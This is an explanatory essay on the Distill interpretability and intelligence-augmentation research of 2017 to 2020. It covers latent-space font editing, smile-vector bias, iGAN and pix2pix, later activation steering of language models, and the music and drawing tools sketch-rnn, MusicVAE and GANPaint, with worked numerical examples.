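# The Distill programme for interpretability as a tool for human thought, 2017 to 2020

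## The origins of the programme and the terms it uses

The Distill programme was a body of research and interface design that a small group of researchers and designers published between 2017 and 2020, mostly in the online journal Distill. The group studied the internal workings of machine learning models, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. A trained model may sort photographs very accurately even though nobody, including its makers, can say how. The group wanted to find out how, as did many other researchers, who call this study interpretability. The group's less common idea was that people could learn to think with a model's internal way of representing a photograph or a typeface, if someone built the right interface to it.

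The idea comes out of an argument about what computers are for, and that argument is much older than the models.

### Augmenting a person and automating a task

The first electronic computers were used for calculation. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first general-purpose one, to compute artillery firing tables, and such machines ran jobs in batches, with no real-time interaction. Douglas Engelbart's report *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), written at the research institute SRI for the US Air Force, proposed using computers to augment the intellect. By this he meant raising a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their own needs, and solve it. Under that definition, better understanding is a gain in its own right, alongside faster and better solutions.

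Engelbart illustrated the direction of the work with a fictional architect, who sits at a screen three feet on a side and has a computer for a "clerk". The architect enters an excavation, a six-inch floor slab and some concrete walls, and looks at each result before deciding on the next change. The clerk draws whatever view he wants, fetches catalogue data, and computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. As the architect works, his lists grow into a linked structure that records the thinking behind the design. Another architect or the client can load that structure and explore it.

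Engelbart's architect delegates the drawing and the arithmetic to the computer but still solves the design problem himself. If the same task were automated, he would give the computer the site and the requirements and get back a design for a building.

Engelbart expected more from this than convenience because, he argued, people never tackle complex problems with native ability alone. They work through artifacts, language (the concepts with which a person models the world, and the symbols for them), methods, and training in all of these. He treated the person and these aids as one system, and thought that changing one part could reorganise the rest. For example, he imagined a writing machine that could copy any printed line at the sweep of a stylus. This would make drafts easy to rearrange, so writers could put down thoughts in any order, sort them later, and manage more complicated trains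 of thought than before. Engelbart accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his goal because he thought the whole system would become more intelligent, while the person's native intelligence stayed the same.

Intelligence augmentation (IA) later influenced Alan Kay at Xerox PARC and Steve Jobs at Apple. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) wrote that IA had often competed with artificial intelligence for money and talent, and proposed combining the two fields. They called the combined field artificial intelligence augmentation (AIA), meaning the use of AI systems to help develop new methods of intelligence augmentation. Their argument relies on terms that recur throughout the programme.

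A *cognitive technology* is an invented representation or operation that people internalise until they think with it. Descartes introduced one in 1637, when he explained how to express geometry in algebra. A student who has internalised his method can think of a circle as an equation and an equation as a curve.

*Cognitive outsourcing* means handing a problem to a machine and receiving an answer. For example, someone who asks a computer for the best move in a position in the board game Go may understand the game no better afterwards.

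*Cognitive transformation* is a change in the representations and operations a person thinks with. Carter and Nielsen give the everyday example of a practised Photoshop user who decides to apply the clone stamp (a brush that copies one part of a picture over another) to a certain layer, a thought nobody could have had before the software existed.

Carter and Nielsen considered outsourcing important but thought transformation was more profound. The two overlap in practice because a single tool can do both. Engelbart's architect uses a machine to calculate glare, and the same machine helps him think about his building in a new way. The 2017 essay relies on worked examples and history, and contains no measurements of how such tools affect the people who use them. The claim that software changes how people think remains contentious.

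### What a neural network computes

The AI systems in question are neural networks, and a picture of nine pixels is enough to introduce the terms. Let 0 stand for black and 1 for white:

```
0 0 1
0 0 1
1 1 1
```

A window two pixels wide and two pixels high fits over this picture in four positions. At each position, two small calculations, called feature detectors, run on the pixels in the window. Detector A adds the two right-hand pixels and subtracts the two left-hand ones, so its result is high where the picture turns from dark to light from left to right. Detector B adds the two lower pixels and subtracts the two upper ones, so its result is high where the picture turns from dark to light from top to bottom. Many networks replace negative results with zero, but there are none here.

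| Position of the window | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 |

Each of the eight numbers is an *activation*, the output of one *neuron*. A neuron here is one detector at one position. A *channel* is one detector at every position, shown as a column of the table. Each row is the *activation vector* for one position. The vector (1, 1) at the bottom right describes the inner corner of the white shape as a little of each edge. All eight neurons together form a *layer*. The next layer runs its own detectors over these eight numbers instead of the pixels, and one of those detectors might combine A and B to respond to corners.

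The pluses and minuses inside the detectors are called *weights*. A person can choose them by hand in this toy example, but in a real network training sets them through small adjustments over millions of examples, so nobody knows in advance what a given channel will detect.

Most of the programme's work on classifiers used one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014. It takes a photograph and assigns probabilities to 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever". In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) asked readers to imagine the activations of any one layer as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. The table above is a small example, two by two by two, but a layer in InceptionV1 can have hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons. A single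 cell of the cube is one neuron's activation, a column through all the channels is the activation vector at one position in the photograph, and a flat sheet is one channel across the whole photograph. For example, a sheet might show where in the photograph a detector for floppy ears responded, while a column shows everything the layer detected at one position, such as a dog's left ear.

The Distill researchers chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to people, though they did not yet know why. They published code so that others could try the same methods on other models. Because InceptionV1 is a favourable case, its readability is weak evidence that networks in general are readable.

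A *generative model* is a different sort of network that works in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning a few numbers into a whole picture. Suppose a model takes two numbers and produces a nine-pixel picture. The first number sets the brightness of the right-hand column, the second sets the brightness of the bottom row, and the pixel they share takes the brighter of the two. The input (1, 1) produces the picture above, (1, 0) leaves only the white column, and (0.5, 1) gives a grey column above a white row. The set of all such inputs is the model's *latent space*, and each point in it corresponds to a picture. Moving through that space changes the picture in meaningful ways, whereas changing pixels one at a time mostly produces noise. The generative model in Carter and Nielsen's font tool uses 40 numbers to produce a letter of 4,096 pixels (64 by 64).

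### The precursors

Engelbart's influence on the programme came largely through Michael Nielsen, a theoretical physicist turned writer on tools for thought. Nielsen (2015) made slides from the 1962 report for a small discussion group in August of that year. In the essay *Thought as a Technology*, Nielsen (2016) described a cognitive technology as an external artifact that people internalise, with language as the leading example. He noted that experts often have private mental pictures that never reach the textbooks, and suggested that designers can build these into an interface. They can also build in a deep principle of the subject, so that learning the interface begins to coincide with learning the subject. He thought Photoshop achieves this, because someone who masters its layers and brushes has learned much of image manipulation, but that Microsoft Word does not, because someone can master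 it and still write badly.

In that essay, people have to come up with the new representations. A year later, Carter and Nielsen added that some of these representations might come from a trained model.

Chris Olah had meanwhile approached the matter from machine learning. A layer with hundreds of channels produces activation vectors with hundreds of entries, and nobody can look directly at a space with that many dimensions. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015) discussed techniques for visualizing high-dimensional data and wrote that his real goal went beyond making pictures. He saw the techniques as "basic building blocks" for understanding what goes on inside deep neural networks. The group's best-known article on interfaces, published three years later, has "building blocks" in its title.

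The third precursor was *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog named after the Inception network design. It described two ways to generate images with an image classifier. In the first, they started with random noise and gradually adjusted it until the network classified it as, for example, a banana. This worked poorly until they also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in natural images. The method could also help diagnose what a network had learned incorrectly. When they generated images of dumbbells, every one included a muscular arm, perhaps because no training image showed a dumbbell without one. In the second method, they fed in an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and repeatedly strengthened whatever that layer detected, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird.

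Mordvintsev and colleagues released the code as DeepDream two weeks later, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote in a blog post that it grew into a small art movement. The later work took its basic technique from DeepDream, which optimised an image until it excited a chosen part of a network. But DeepDream amplified whatever a whole layer responded to, so its pictures could not show what any single neuron did. The group's 2017 work in Distill looked at individual neurons.

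### The people, the journal and the main articles

The group was small and its members changed employers. Olah was an intern at Google at the time of DeepDream and a research scientist at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, in 2018. By March 2020 he was at OpenAI. Shan Carter, who made the interactive diagrams for the 2017 essay, also moved from Google to OpenAI. Nielsen drafted the essay's text. *Cognitive Artifacts*, an essay on the psychology of such tools, gives his affiliation as Y Combinator, a start-up investor that also ran a research arm.

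The interface work began in 2015, when Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer, built demonstrations that combined pictures of features with activations. Olah generalised the approach in early 2017. Arvind Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher at Google Brain with a background in data visualisation and human-computer interaction, made most of the final interfaces for the 2018 article. Ian Johnson built the diagram of neuron groups and worked with Olah and Satyanarayan on the article's central framing. Ludwig Schubert, Olah and Mordvintsev wrote Lucid, the software library used to make the pictures. Schubert too had moved to OpenAI by 2020.

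Distill operated informally for some months before it launched as an open-access journal in 2017, and it went on hiatus in 2021. In an August 2018 editorial, its volunteer editors counted 12 papers (Distill, 2018). They also described the best explanations as interfaces to ideas rather than a layer of polish, which is very close to Nielsen's view of software. The journal and the programme also shared people. Satyanarayan joined the editors that month, and the editors acknowledged that social ties in such a small community often required them to bring in an independent acting editor. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had an independent acting editor and three reviewers.

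The main articles appeared in this order:

- 2017: *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, showed what individual neurons in InceptionV1 respond to.
- 4 December 2017: *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, by Carter and Nielsen, named AIA and presented the font tool.
- 6 March 2018: *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson, Carter, Schubert, Katherine Ye and Mordvintsev, combined several interpretability techniques into interactive diagrams.
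- March 2019: *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* mapped the combinations of neurons that fire together. Carter (2019) announced it for Google as joint work with colleagues at OpenAI.
- 10 March 2020: Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned from activations to the weights between neurons, in search of the algorithms they carry out.
- 2020: *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorted the neurons of the network's early layers into families. Dynamically Typed, a newsletter that admired it, also passed on its authors' own caution that the sorting might help people and still be somewhat arbitrary.

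### Two strands

The list contains two kinds of work. Carter and Nielsen's essay treats generative models as creative tools, with which a designer moves through a latent space to make new letters, shoes or landscapes. The other articles build interfaces to the inside of classifiers, for users who want to know why the network classified a photograph as a Labrador. Both kinds share the conviction that an abstraction is of little use to people until an interface gives it a form they can work with, an idea that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* takes from Nielsen's essays.

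Carter and Nielsen expected a community to form around AIA within a few years, with its own workshops, conferences and standards. Their long-term test was whether creators widely use the tools, artists develop remarkable new styles with them, and scientists in other fields reach an understanding they could not have reached otherwise. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues hoped instead for human oversight of AI systems, and for systems that are fair and safe.

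The two strands also differ in how much error they can tolerate. Carter and Nielsen noted that artists were doing interesting things with imperfect generative models, and wondered whether flawed models might be better for art than ideal ones. But an interface to a classifier fails if it leads its user to a false belief about the network, even if the picture it shows is striking.

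## How the font tool edits designs through a model's latent space

The font tool is the main example in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. It runs in a web browser, where a designer picks a starting font and makes it bolder, more slanted or narrower. The designer can also add a new control without programming. For example, to make a control for serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters), the designer drags 5 to 10 fonts with serifs into one box and 5 to 10 without them into another. The tool uses these examples to calculate how to add serifs to any starting font or remove them.

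### From examples to a vector

The tool uses a variational autoencoder, a kind of generative model. An encoder turns a 4,096-pixel picture into a list of 40 numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. Training adjusts the model's weights until the decoder's picture is close to the original. The list is too short to record each pixel separately, so the model has to rely on regularities that many fonts share. Each list is a point in latent space, and training adds random noise to the lists so that nearby points tend to produce similar pictures. James Wexler trained the model on more than 50,000 fonts that Erik Bernhardsson had scraped from the web.

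To make a font bolder, the tool needs the direction in latent space that corresponds to boldness. It uses a technique that Larsen and colleagues introduced in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015). They averaged the latent vectors of pictures that had some quality and subtracted the average for pictures that lacked it. The result is an attribute vector, and Carter and Nielsen call the one for bold fonts the bolding vector.

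The calculation is easier to follow with two latent numbers than with 40. Suppose a designer chooses two bold fonts and two that are not bold:

| Font | Latent vector |
|---|---|
| Bold example 1 | (1.8, 1.4) |
| Bold example 2 | (2.2, 0.6) |
| Average of the bold examples | (2, 1) |
| Non-bold example 1 | (0.2, 0.9) |
| Non-bold example 2 | (0.8, 0.1) |
| Average of the non-bold examples | (0.5, 0.5) |

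The bolding vector v is (2, 1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). To make a font bolder, the tool adds some of this vector to the font's own latent vector z. The amount is t. For a font at (1, 3) and t = 0.5:

```
z' = z + t·v
   = (1, 3) + 0.5 × (1.5, 0.5)
   = (1.75, 3.25)
```

The decoder then draws the letter from the point (1.75, 3.25). Setting t = 1 would move the font further, to (2.5, 3.5), and setting t = −0.5 would make it lighter, at (0.25, 2.75).

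The tool averages over several fonts because any two fonts differ in many ways besides weight. If wide and narrow fonts are about equally common in both boxes, their widths roughly cancel in the subtraction. But with only 5 to 10 fonts in a box, some accidental differences may well remain. If most of the bold examples are slanted, for instance, the vector will slant a letter as well as thicken it.

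In the real tool's model, all latent vectors have the same length, but plain addition changes the length. In the example above, it grows from about 3.16 to 3.69. One fix would be to shrink the new vector from (1.75, 3.25) to (1.50, 2.78), which restores the old length and keeps the direction. Carter and Nielsen mention that their tool uses a more sophisticated kind of addition for this reason, but they consider plain addition the right way to picture the operation.

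White (2016) explained in *Sampling Generative Networks* why length can matter even in models without such a rule. If a latent vector consists of 100 random numbers from a standard bell curve, its length is nearly always close to 10. But the midpoint of a straight line between two such vectors has a length of about 7, which almost never occurs during training, and pictures generated from it tend to be weak. White therefore moved between points along an arc, as if on the surface of a sphere.

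### What the model picked up from the fonts

Adding pixels all around a letter's edges, the obvious way to make it bold, gives a different result from a real bold typeface. Carter and Nielsen compared the two for Georgia and Helvetica. Adding pixels made the letters taller than the real bold versions, which keep the original height. In the real bold Georgia, the left stroke of their sample letter hardly changes, while the right stroke thickens a great deal, but only on one side. Adding pixels also quickly fills in the enclosed space at the top of a capital "A".

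When the font tool makes an "A" bolder, the crossbar moves down and the inner edges of the strokes fill out more slowly than the outer ones, so the enclosed space stays open. Type designers do the same to keep the letter legible. The tool also roughly preserves the letter's height. The model learned both rules, without anyone programming them, from training fonts that included many bold letters by professional designers. Carter and Nielsen thought it would take immense work to write all such rules into a conventional program.

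The essay's evidence is a handful of letters that readers can inspect, with no count of how often the enclosed space survives across thousands of fonts. The essay also concedes that the rule about enclosed space is only implicit in the model. A user gets an "A" with an open top but no statement of the principle, and has to notice it by playing with the tool. The essay says it would be better if the model found important principles itself and displayed them in the interface.

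Some of the failures are easy to see. Many generated fonts leave out the tail of the capital "Q", which turns it into an "O". The tail covers few pixels, so perhaps omitting it added little to the model's training error. When a user makes a letter much bolder, its edges become rough and its serifs start to disappear. White's work suggests this may happen because a large step can end in a part of the latent space with few training examples.

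### The smile vector

Other failures are harder to notice because the pictures look fine. White ran an online service that added or removed smiles in photographs of faces, using an attribute vector made from CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. Adding a smile also made the face more feminine, and removing one made it more masculine.

The smile vector also made faces look more female because women smiled more often than men in the photographs. Smiling men made up 17% of the collection, unsmiling men 25%, smiling women 31% and unsmiling women 27%. Men were therefore about 35% of the smiling faces and 48% of the unsmiling ones. If one latent number were 1 for men and 0 for women, its average would be 0.35 for the smiling group and 0.48 for the unsmiling group. The smile vector is the difference between these averages, so it would contain −0.13 in that place, and adding a smile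 would also move the face slightly towards the female end.

White corrected this by duplicating photographs until the groups were balanced and recomputing the averages. The same method let him change smiling without changing whether the mouth was open, and vice versa, though the two go together in most photographs. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* had already warned about correlated qualities such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and in its examples being a man was correlated with having a moustache.

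Balancing only works if someone has labelled the unwanted quality. White found that a vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, probably because the people who labelled CelebA tended to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA had no label for brightness, so he could not balance the data for it. Instead he blurred a large set of photographs with software, encoded the sharp and blurred versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Since each pair of pictures differed only in blur, the new vector did not change the brightness.

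This remedy requires a program that can produce the desired quality. Software can blur a photograph, but the equivalent program for bold type does the crude thickening that the font tool was meant to improve on. A designer who builds a new control from a few examples will usually have neither a full set of labels nor a program like White's blur filter. Carter and Nielsen thought people could often correct a bias once they knew about it, but saw no clear way to be sure of finding every bias.

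### Drawing with constraints

An attribute vector is a poor way to change one part of a picture, such as the height of a shoe's heel. Drawing on the picture itself is more natural. In *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) built an interface that accepts rough strokes and finds a realistic picture to match them. Carter and Nielsen call it an interactive generative adversarial network, or iGAN.

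A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a latent vector into a picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph or came from the generator. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase the discriminator's errors. Zhu and colleagues trained their shoe model on 50,000 photographs from the online shop Zappos. Its generator turned 100 latent numbers into a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

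The user has three brushes. One sets the colour of a region, another sketches an outline, and the third drags part of the picture to a new place. After each stroke, the program searches for a latent vector z whose picture agrees with the strokes but which stays near the latent vector z₀ of the current picture. Zhu and colleagues wrote this as a quantity to make as small as possible:

```
Σ_g ‖f_g(G(z)) − v_g‖²  +  λ_s·‖z − z₀‖²  +  E_D
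```

G(z) is the picture that the generator makes from z. Each stroke g sets a target value v_g, such as the colour black, and f_g measures the picture's current value there. The first term adds up the squared differences between the two over all the strokes. The second grows with the distance from the current picture, weighted by λ_s (5 in the experiments). The optional penalty E_D is higher when the discriminator classifies the picture as fake. It improved the pictures slightly, but the authors left it off by default to keep the tool fast.

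The nine-pixel model from the previous section, whose two numbers set the brightness of the right-hand column and the bottom row, shows what the search does. Start at z₀ = (0, 1), a white bottom row with everything else black, and suppose the user paints the top right pixel white. With λ_s = 0.25 and no realism term, the program has to minimise

```
(z₁ − 1)² + 0.25·(z₁ − 0)² + 0.25·(z₂ − 1)²
```

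The smallest value is at z = (0.8, 1). The painted pixel rises to 0.8, a compromise between the stroke and the old picture. The pixel below it also rises to 0.8, although the user never touched it, because this model can only brighten the column as a whole.

Something similar happens with the shoes on a larger scale. In a demonstration Carter and Nielsen describe, a user fills in the sole, and the whole shoe becomes narrower and sleeker, black piping appears above the white sole, and red spreads over the upper. These added details help someone who cannot draw a convincing shoe, but are less helpful to someone who wanted to change only the sole. The λ_s term limits these side effects but does not rule them out.

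Each update of the latent vector took 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the picture changed as the user drew. One set of strokes can fit many different shoes, so the program also started the search from 64 slightly different points and offered the nine best results. A slider let the user stop anywhere between the original and the edited version.

The generated pictures were small and lacked detail, so when the user started from a real photograph, Zhu and colleagues estimated how shapes and colours had changed in the generated version and applied those changes to the original. They asked online workers to judge whether pictures looked realistic. The workers judged 91.5% of real photographs realistic, compared with 14.3% of the generator's raw pictures, 48.7% of photographs with transferred changes in shape, and 25.9% of those with transferred changes in both shape and colour. Keeping the original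 photograph's texture helped, but workers still rejected more than half of the edited photographs. The study did not test whether users got the shoe they had in mind. The method worked less well on general scenes than on product photographs, and its brushes could not change texture.

### Sketches without a latent space

The third system in the essay is pix2pix, from *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016). It turns one kind of picture into another, such as an outline of a cat into something like a photograph, and learns from pairs of pictures. As in other GANs, a generator trains against a discriminator, but here the discriminator receives the outline and the photograph together and classifies the pair as real or generated. Training also penalises pixel-by-pixel differences between the generated picture and the true one.

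Pix2pix has no latent vector for a user to adjust. Isola and colleagues tried giving the generator random numbers along with the outline, but it learned to ignore them. In the final system, the only randomness came from switching off some neurons at random, and the results for one outline varied little. A user therefore cannot move a finished cat along a "fluffier" direction or ask for the nearest cat that fits a new stroke, and has to draw a different outline to get a different cat.

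Pix2pix also does not keep its results close to ordinary cats, because it fills in whatever outline it receives. The iGAN, by contrast, can only return pictures that its generator makes from some latent vector, so a very strange stroke produces a compromise with a normal shoe. Carter and Nielsen show a "spiral cat" made with pix2pix and mention cats in the form of bread. They describe the network as improvising on drawings unlike any in its training data, and they take this as evidence that such tools can produce surprising images as well as clichés.

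Isola and colleagues judged the same behaviour less favourably. Their gallery of the worst results lists "difficulty in handling unusual inputs" among the common failures, along with blemishes where the outline leaves large areas empty. Both views seem right for their purposes, since an artist may prefer the strange cat that would disappoint someone who wants a correct reconstruction from a strange outline. The system attracted many artists and programmers soon after its release, and Christopher Hesse's cat-drawing page became especially popular.

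### Attribute vectors after 2017

Carter and Nielsen did not expect attribute vectors to last. The method adds the same vector to every starting font, and they saw no reason why one vector should suit every font. Type designers bold serif and sans-serif fonts quite differently. Suppose the right bolding vector were (2, 0) for serif fonts and (0, 2) for sans-serif fonts. Averaging the two gives (1, 1), which moves every font half as far as it should go in one direction and adds an unwanted change in the other. They suggested training a model on pairs of fonts to predict the right vector for each font, and expected much better approaches within a few years. They expected interfaces with similar operations to survive even if the underlying method changed.

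Researchers later used attribute vectors in language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Love", subtracted those for "Hate", and added the difference to the activations at one layer while the model generated text. This made the text more affectionate. In GPT-2-XL, adding a similar vector for weddings at the layer where it worked best raised the share of outputs that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. They cited the smile vectors of Larsen and colleagues and of White as earlier examples.

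Activation steering uses almost the same arithmetic as the font tool. The font tool changes the input from which the decoder draws a letter, whereas activation steering adds its vector partway through the model's calculation, and the later layers compute from the result. Turner and colleagues computed the vector from a single pair of prompts, but others average over many examples, as Carter and Nielsen did with fonts.

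*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the averaged version works on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 144 example texts per concept. In the detection test, the method had to give higher scores to texts that contain the concept. A result of 0.5 on this test is chance and 1 is perfect. In the other test, the method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. These are combined into an overall score, which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

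| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| A trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Fine-tuning the model (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept but far behind at producing it. With every steering method, larger vectors made the model worse at following instructions, much as heavy bolding roughened the edges of letters. The best steering vector came from ReFT-r1, which uses training instead of averaging. This partly supports Carter and Nielsen's view that a trained method would beat simple averages, although ReFT-r1 still uses one fixed direction per concept.

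Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because these language models were trained to follow instructions. Their paper defends steering with sparse features, a related method. The font model accepted no written instructions, so its users could not prompt it instead.

The essay's concern about a single constant step has more direct support. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested steering in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. For each example, he measured how closely the difference between the activations for the two answers aligned with the average difference. Steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and also where the average direction separated the two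 kinds of answer well. In the serif and sans-serif example, each correct step is 45 degrees away from the average, the kind of disagreement that went with unreliable steering in Braun's data. He concluded that one straight direction is often too simple for the behaviour in question. His evidence comes from one model and a narrow kind of question, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which covers five models, also distinguishes cases where the difference of averages works from cases that need a nonlinear method. It adds a third group where no method can work.

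Carter and Nielsen were therefore largely right about the weakness of attribute vectors but wrong about how long people would use them. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (September 2026) still computed its vectors as differences between two averages, to control a model's language and behaviour at the same time. The ease of computing them probably explains much of this continued use, since a researcher needs only two sets of examples and a subtraction, with no training.

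## Drawing, music and image tools, and which of them creators adopted

The font tool changes a whole letter at once, but people draw stroke by stroke and write tunes note by note. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* mentions other examples of artificial intelligence augmentation, including a drawing system called sketch-rnn and a model that blends musical phrases. Google's Magenta project, which builds machine learning tools for artists and musicians, released models of both kinds.

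### Sketch-rnn

Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, trained a model on drawings from *Quick, Draw!*, an online game that gives players less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. They used 70,000 drawings for each class of object, such as cats or fire engines. The model stores a drawing as a list of pen movements instead of a grid of pixels. A capital T, for instance, takes five rows:

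| Move right | Move up | Pen after this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | on the paper |
| 4 | 0 | lifted |
| −2 | 0 | on the paper |
| 0 | −5 | lifted |
| 0 | 0 | drawing finished |

The first two rows draw the bar. The pen then moves back to the middle of the bar without drawing, and the fourth row draws the stem.

The decoder produces such rows one at a time. At each step it computes probabilities for the next movement and pen state, samples from them at random, and feeds the result into the next step. In the full model, an encoder also converts an existing drawing into 128 latent numbers, which the decoder receives at every step.

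A simpler version has no encoder. The user draws the first few strokes, and the decoder continues the drawing. Because it picks at random, it can finish the same strokes in many ways, and Ha and Eck hoped artists would find ideas in the results.

The user can also set a number called the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Lowering it makes the likely choices even more likely. Suppose the model gives one pen state a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities don't change. At 0.5, the model squares each one and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.94 and 0.06. Near zero, the model nearly always takes the most likely option.

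With the full model, a user can blend two drawings by mixing their latent vectors, or do arithmetic on the vectors. Ha and Eck subtracted the vector for a pig's head from the vector for a whole pig, which gave them an attribute vector from a single pair of examples. They added it to the vector for a cat's head and got a whole cat.

How well this works depends on a choice in training, which minimises

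```
L_R + w·L_KL
```

L_R is low when the decoder reproduces the training drawings closely. L_KL is low when the latent vectors follow a standard bell curve, which leaves fewer gaps between them. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms. Ha and Eck tested its effect with drawings of hybrids, including a rabbit with crab claws and a person with animal ears. With w at 1, the model drew coherent figures but left out the claws and the ears. With w at 0.25, it tended to keep them, but the drawings were less coherent.

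Sketch-rnn could handle drawings of up to about 300 points. A model trained on 75 classes at once produced muddled mixtures, so most of the experiments used separate models for one class or a few. Ha and Eck hoped that a version trained on better drawings could teach people to draw, and reported that they had become much better at drawing animals while running the experiments. Carter and Nielsen wanted tools to change people in this way, but the evidence here is only the self-report of the tool's two makers.

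### Melodies on a grid

In *A Hierarchical Latent Vector Model for Learning Long-Term Structure in Music*, Roberts, Engel and colleagues (2018) applied the same approach to music. Their model, MusicVAE, turns a passage of up to 16 bars into 512 latent numbers and back. They collected about 1.5 million files in MIDI, a format that records which notes to play, and divided each bar into 16 steps.

An ordinary decoder did badly on long passages. It could predict each note fairly well from the notes just before it, so it made little use of the latent vector, much as the pix2pix generator ignored its random numbers. Moving through the latent space would therefore give a user little influence over the music. Roberts and colleagues split the decoder in two to fix this. A "conductor" network reads the latent vector and produces one summary per bar, and a second network writes the notes of each bar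 from its summary. The second network carries nothing over from one bar to the next, so any structure that spans several bars has to come from the latent vector. On unfamiliar 16-bar melodies, the ordinary decoder reproduced 62% of the steps correctly and the new one 81%. For drum patterns, the figures were 55% and 88%.

Roberts and colleagues also measured what attribute vectors do to a melody, which the font essay had not done for letters. They ranked 370,000 training examples by a quality such as note density, and made an attribute vector from the top and bottom quarters. Then they applied the vector to 256 random points and measured five qualities before and after. Each vector generally changed the intended quality, but there were side effects. For example, making a melody denser reduced one kind of syncopation (notes that fall off the main beat). They thought this was largely because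 their measures overlapped. A program could compute all five qualities from the notes, so it remains unclear how well the method works for qualities that are harder to define, such as ornamentation.

For people who do not program, Roberts, Engel and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Representations of Music to Generate Interactive Musical Palettes*, built a square grid that runs in a web browser. The user puts a two-bar melody or drum beat in each corner, and the program fills an 11 by 11 grid with blends. The closer a square is to a corner, the more of that corner's latent vector goes into it. For a square three tenths of the way across and two tenths of the way down, the blend is

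```
0.56 × top left + 0.24 × top right
  + 0.14 × bottom left + 0.06 × bottom right
```

Dragging a white puck over the grid changes the music without restarting it. The user can also draw a path for the puck to follow during a performance, or drag a good blend into a corner and explore from there.

To see what the model had learned, Roberts and colleagues left three corners silent and filled the fourth with every drum on every step. As the puck moved towards the full corner, drum hits appeared first on the main beats, then on the eighth notes between them, and finally on the sixteenths. If a program gradually added hits at random, most of the patterns between silence and noise would be unlike anything a drummer plays.

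Google's design studio Pie Shop turned MusicVAE into another instrument, Latent Loops. A musician described on Magenta's blog how he composed with it. He had studied music theory and was at first very sceptical of machine learning in music. He put a different ingredient in each corner (a scale, some wide leaps, a sparse off-beat tune and a repeating pattern) rather than writing one balanced melody, and listened to the mixtures. Some were poor, but he saved the interesting ones and edited the notes of those that were almost right. This is a fairly clear case of someone taking up a new operation and planning with it, because he was now composing by choosing a set of corners, although he was also one of the instrument's designers.

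### Painting with a network's units

A palette's user controls only the latent vector that goes into the decoder. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) instead worked on the activations inside a GAN's generator. Each channel there, which they call a unit, covers the whole picture at low resolution.

They first looked for units that match objects people can name. A separate network labelled every pixel in the generated pictures as tree, door, sky and so on. They then compared those labels with the area where each unit was strongly active. A unit's score for an object is the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they cover. If a unit is active over 40 pixels, trees cover 50, and 30 pixels are in both, the score is 30/60, or 0.5. One unit in a model that generated dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, which varied widely in colour, shape and angle.

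A unit that is active wherever there are trees may still have no part in drawing them. To test this, Bau and colleagues set groups of units to zero, then to a fixed high value, and measured how much tree appeared in each case. In a model that draws conference rooms, switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which 20 were chosen. Doing the same for tables and chairs only made them smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. They suggested that the model had learned which objects are essential to a kind of room.

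Switching units on at a chosen place adds an object there. The same 20 door units produced doors whose size and style suited each church, but they produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. Later layers must have suppressed the signal, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how. Their tool, GANPaint, turns these operations into brushes, so a user can paint trees into a scene or erase them. GANPaint changes activations only where the user paints, whereas the iGAN's brushes could change a whole shoe.

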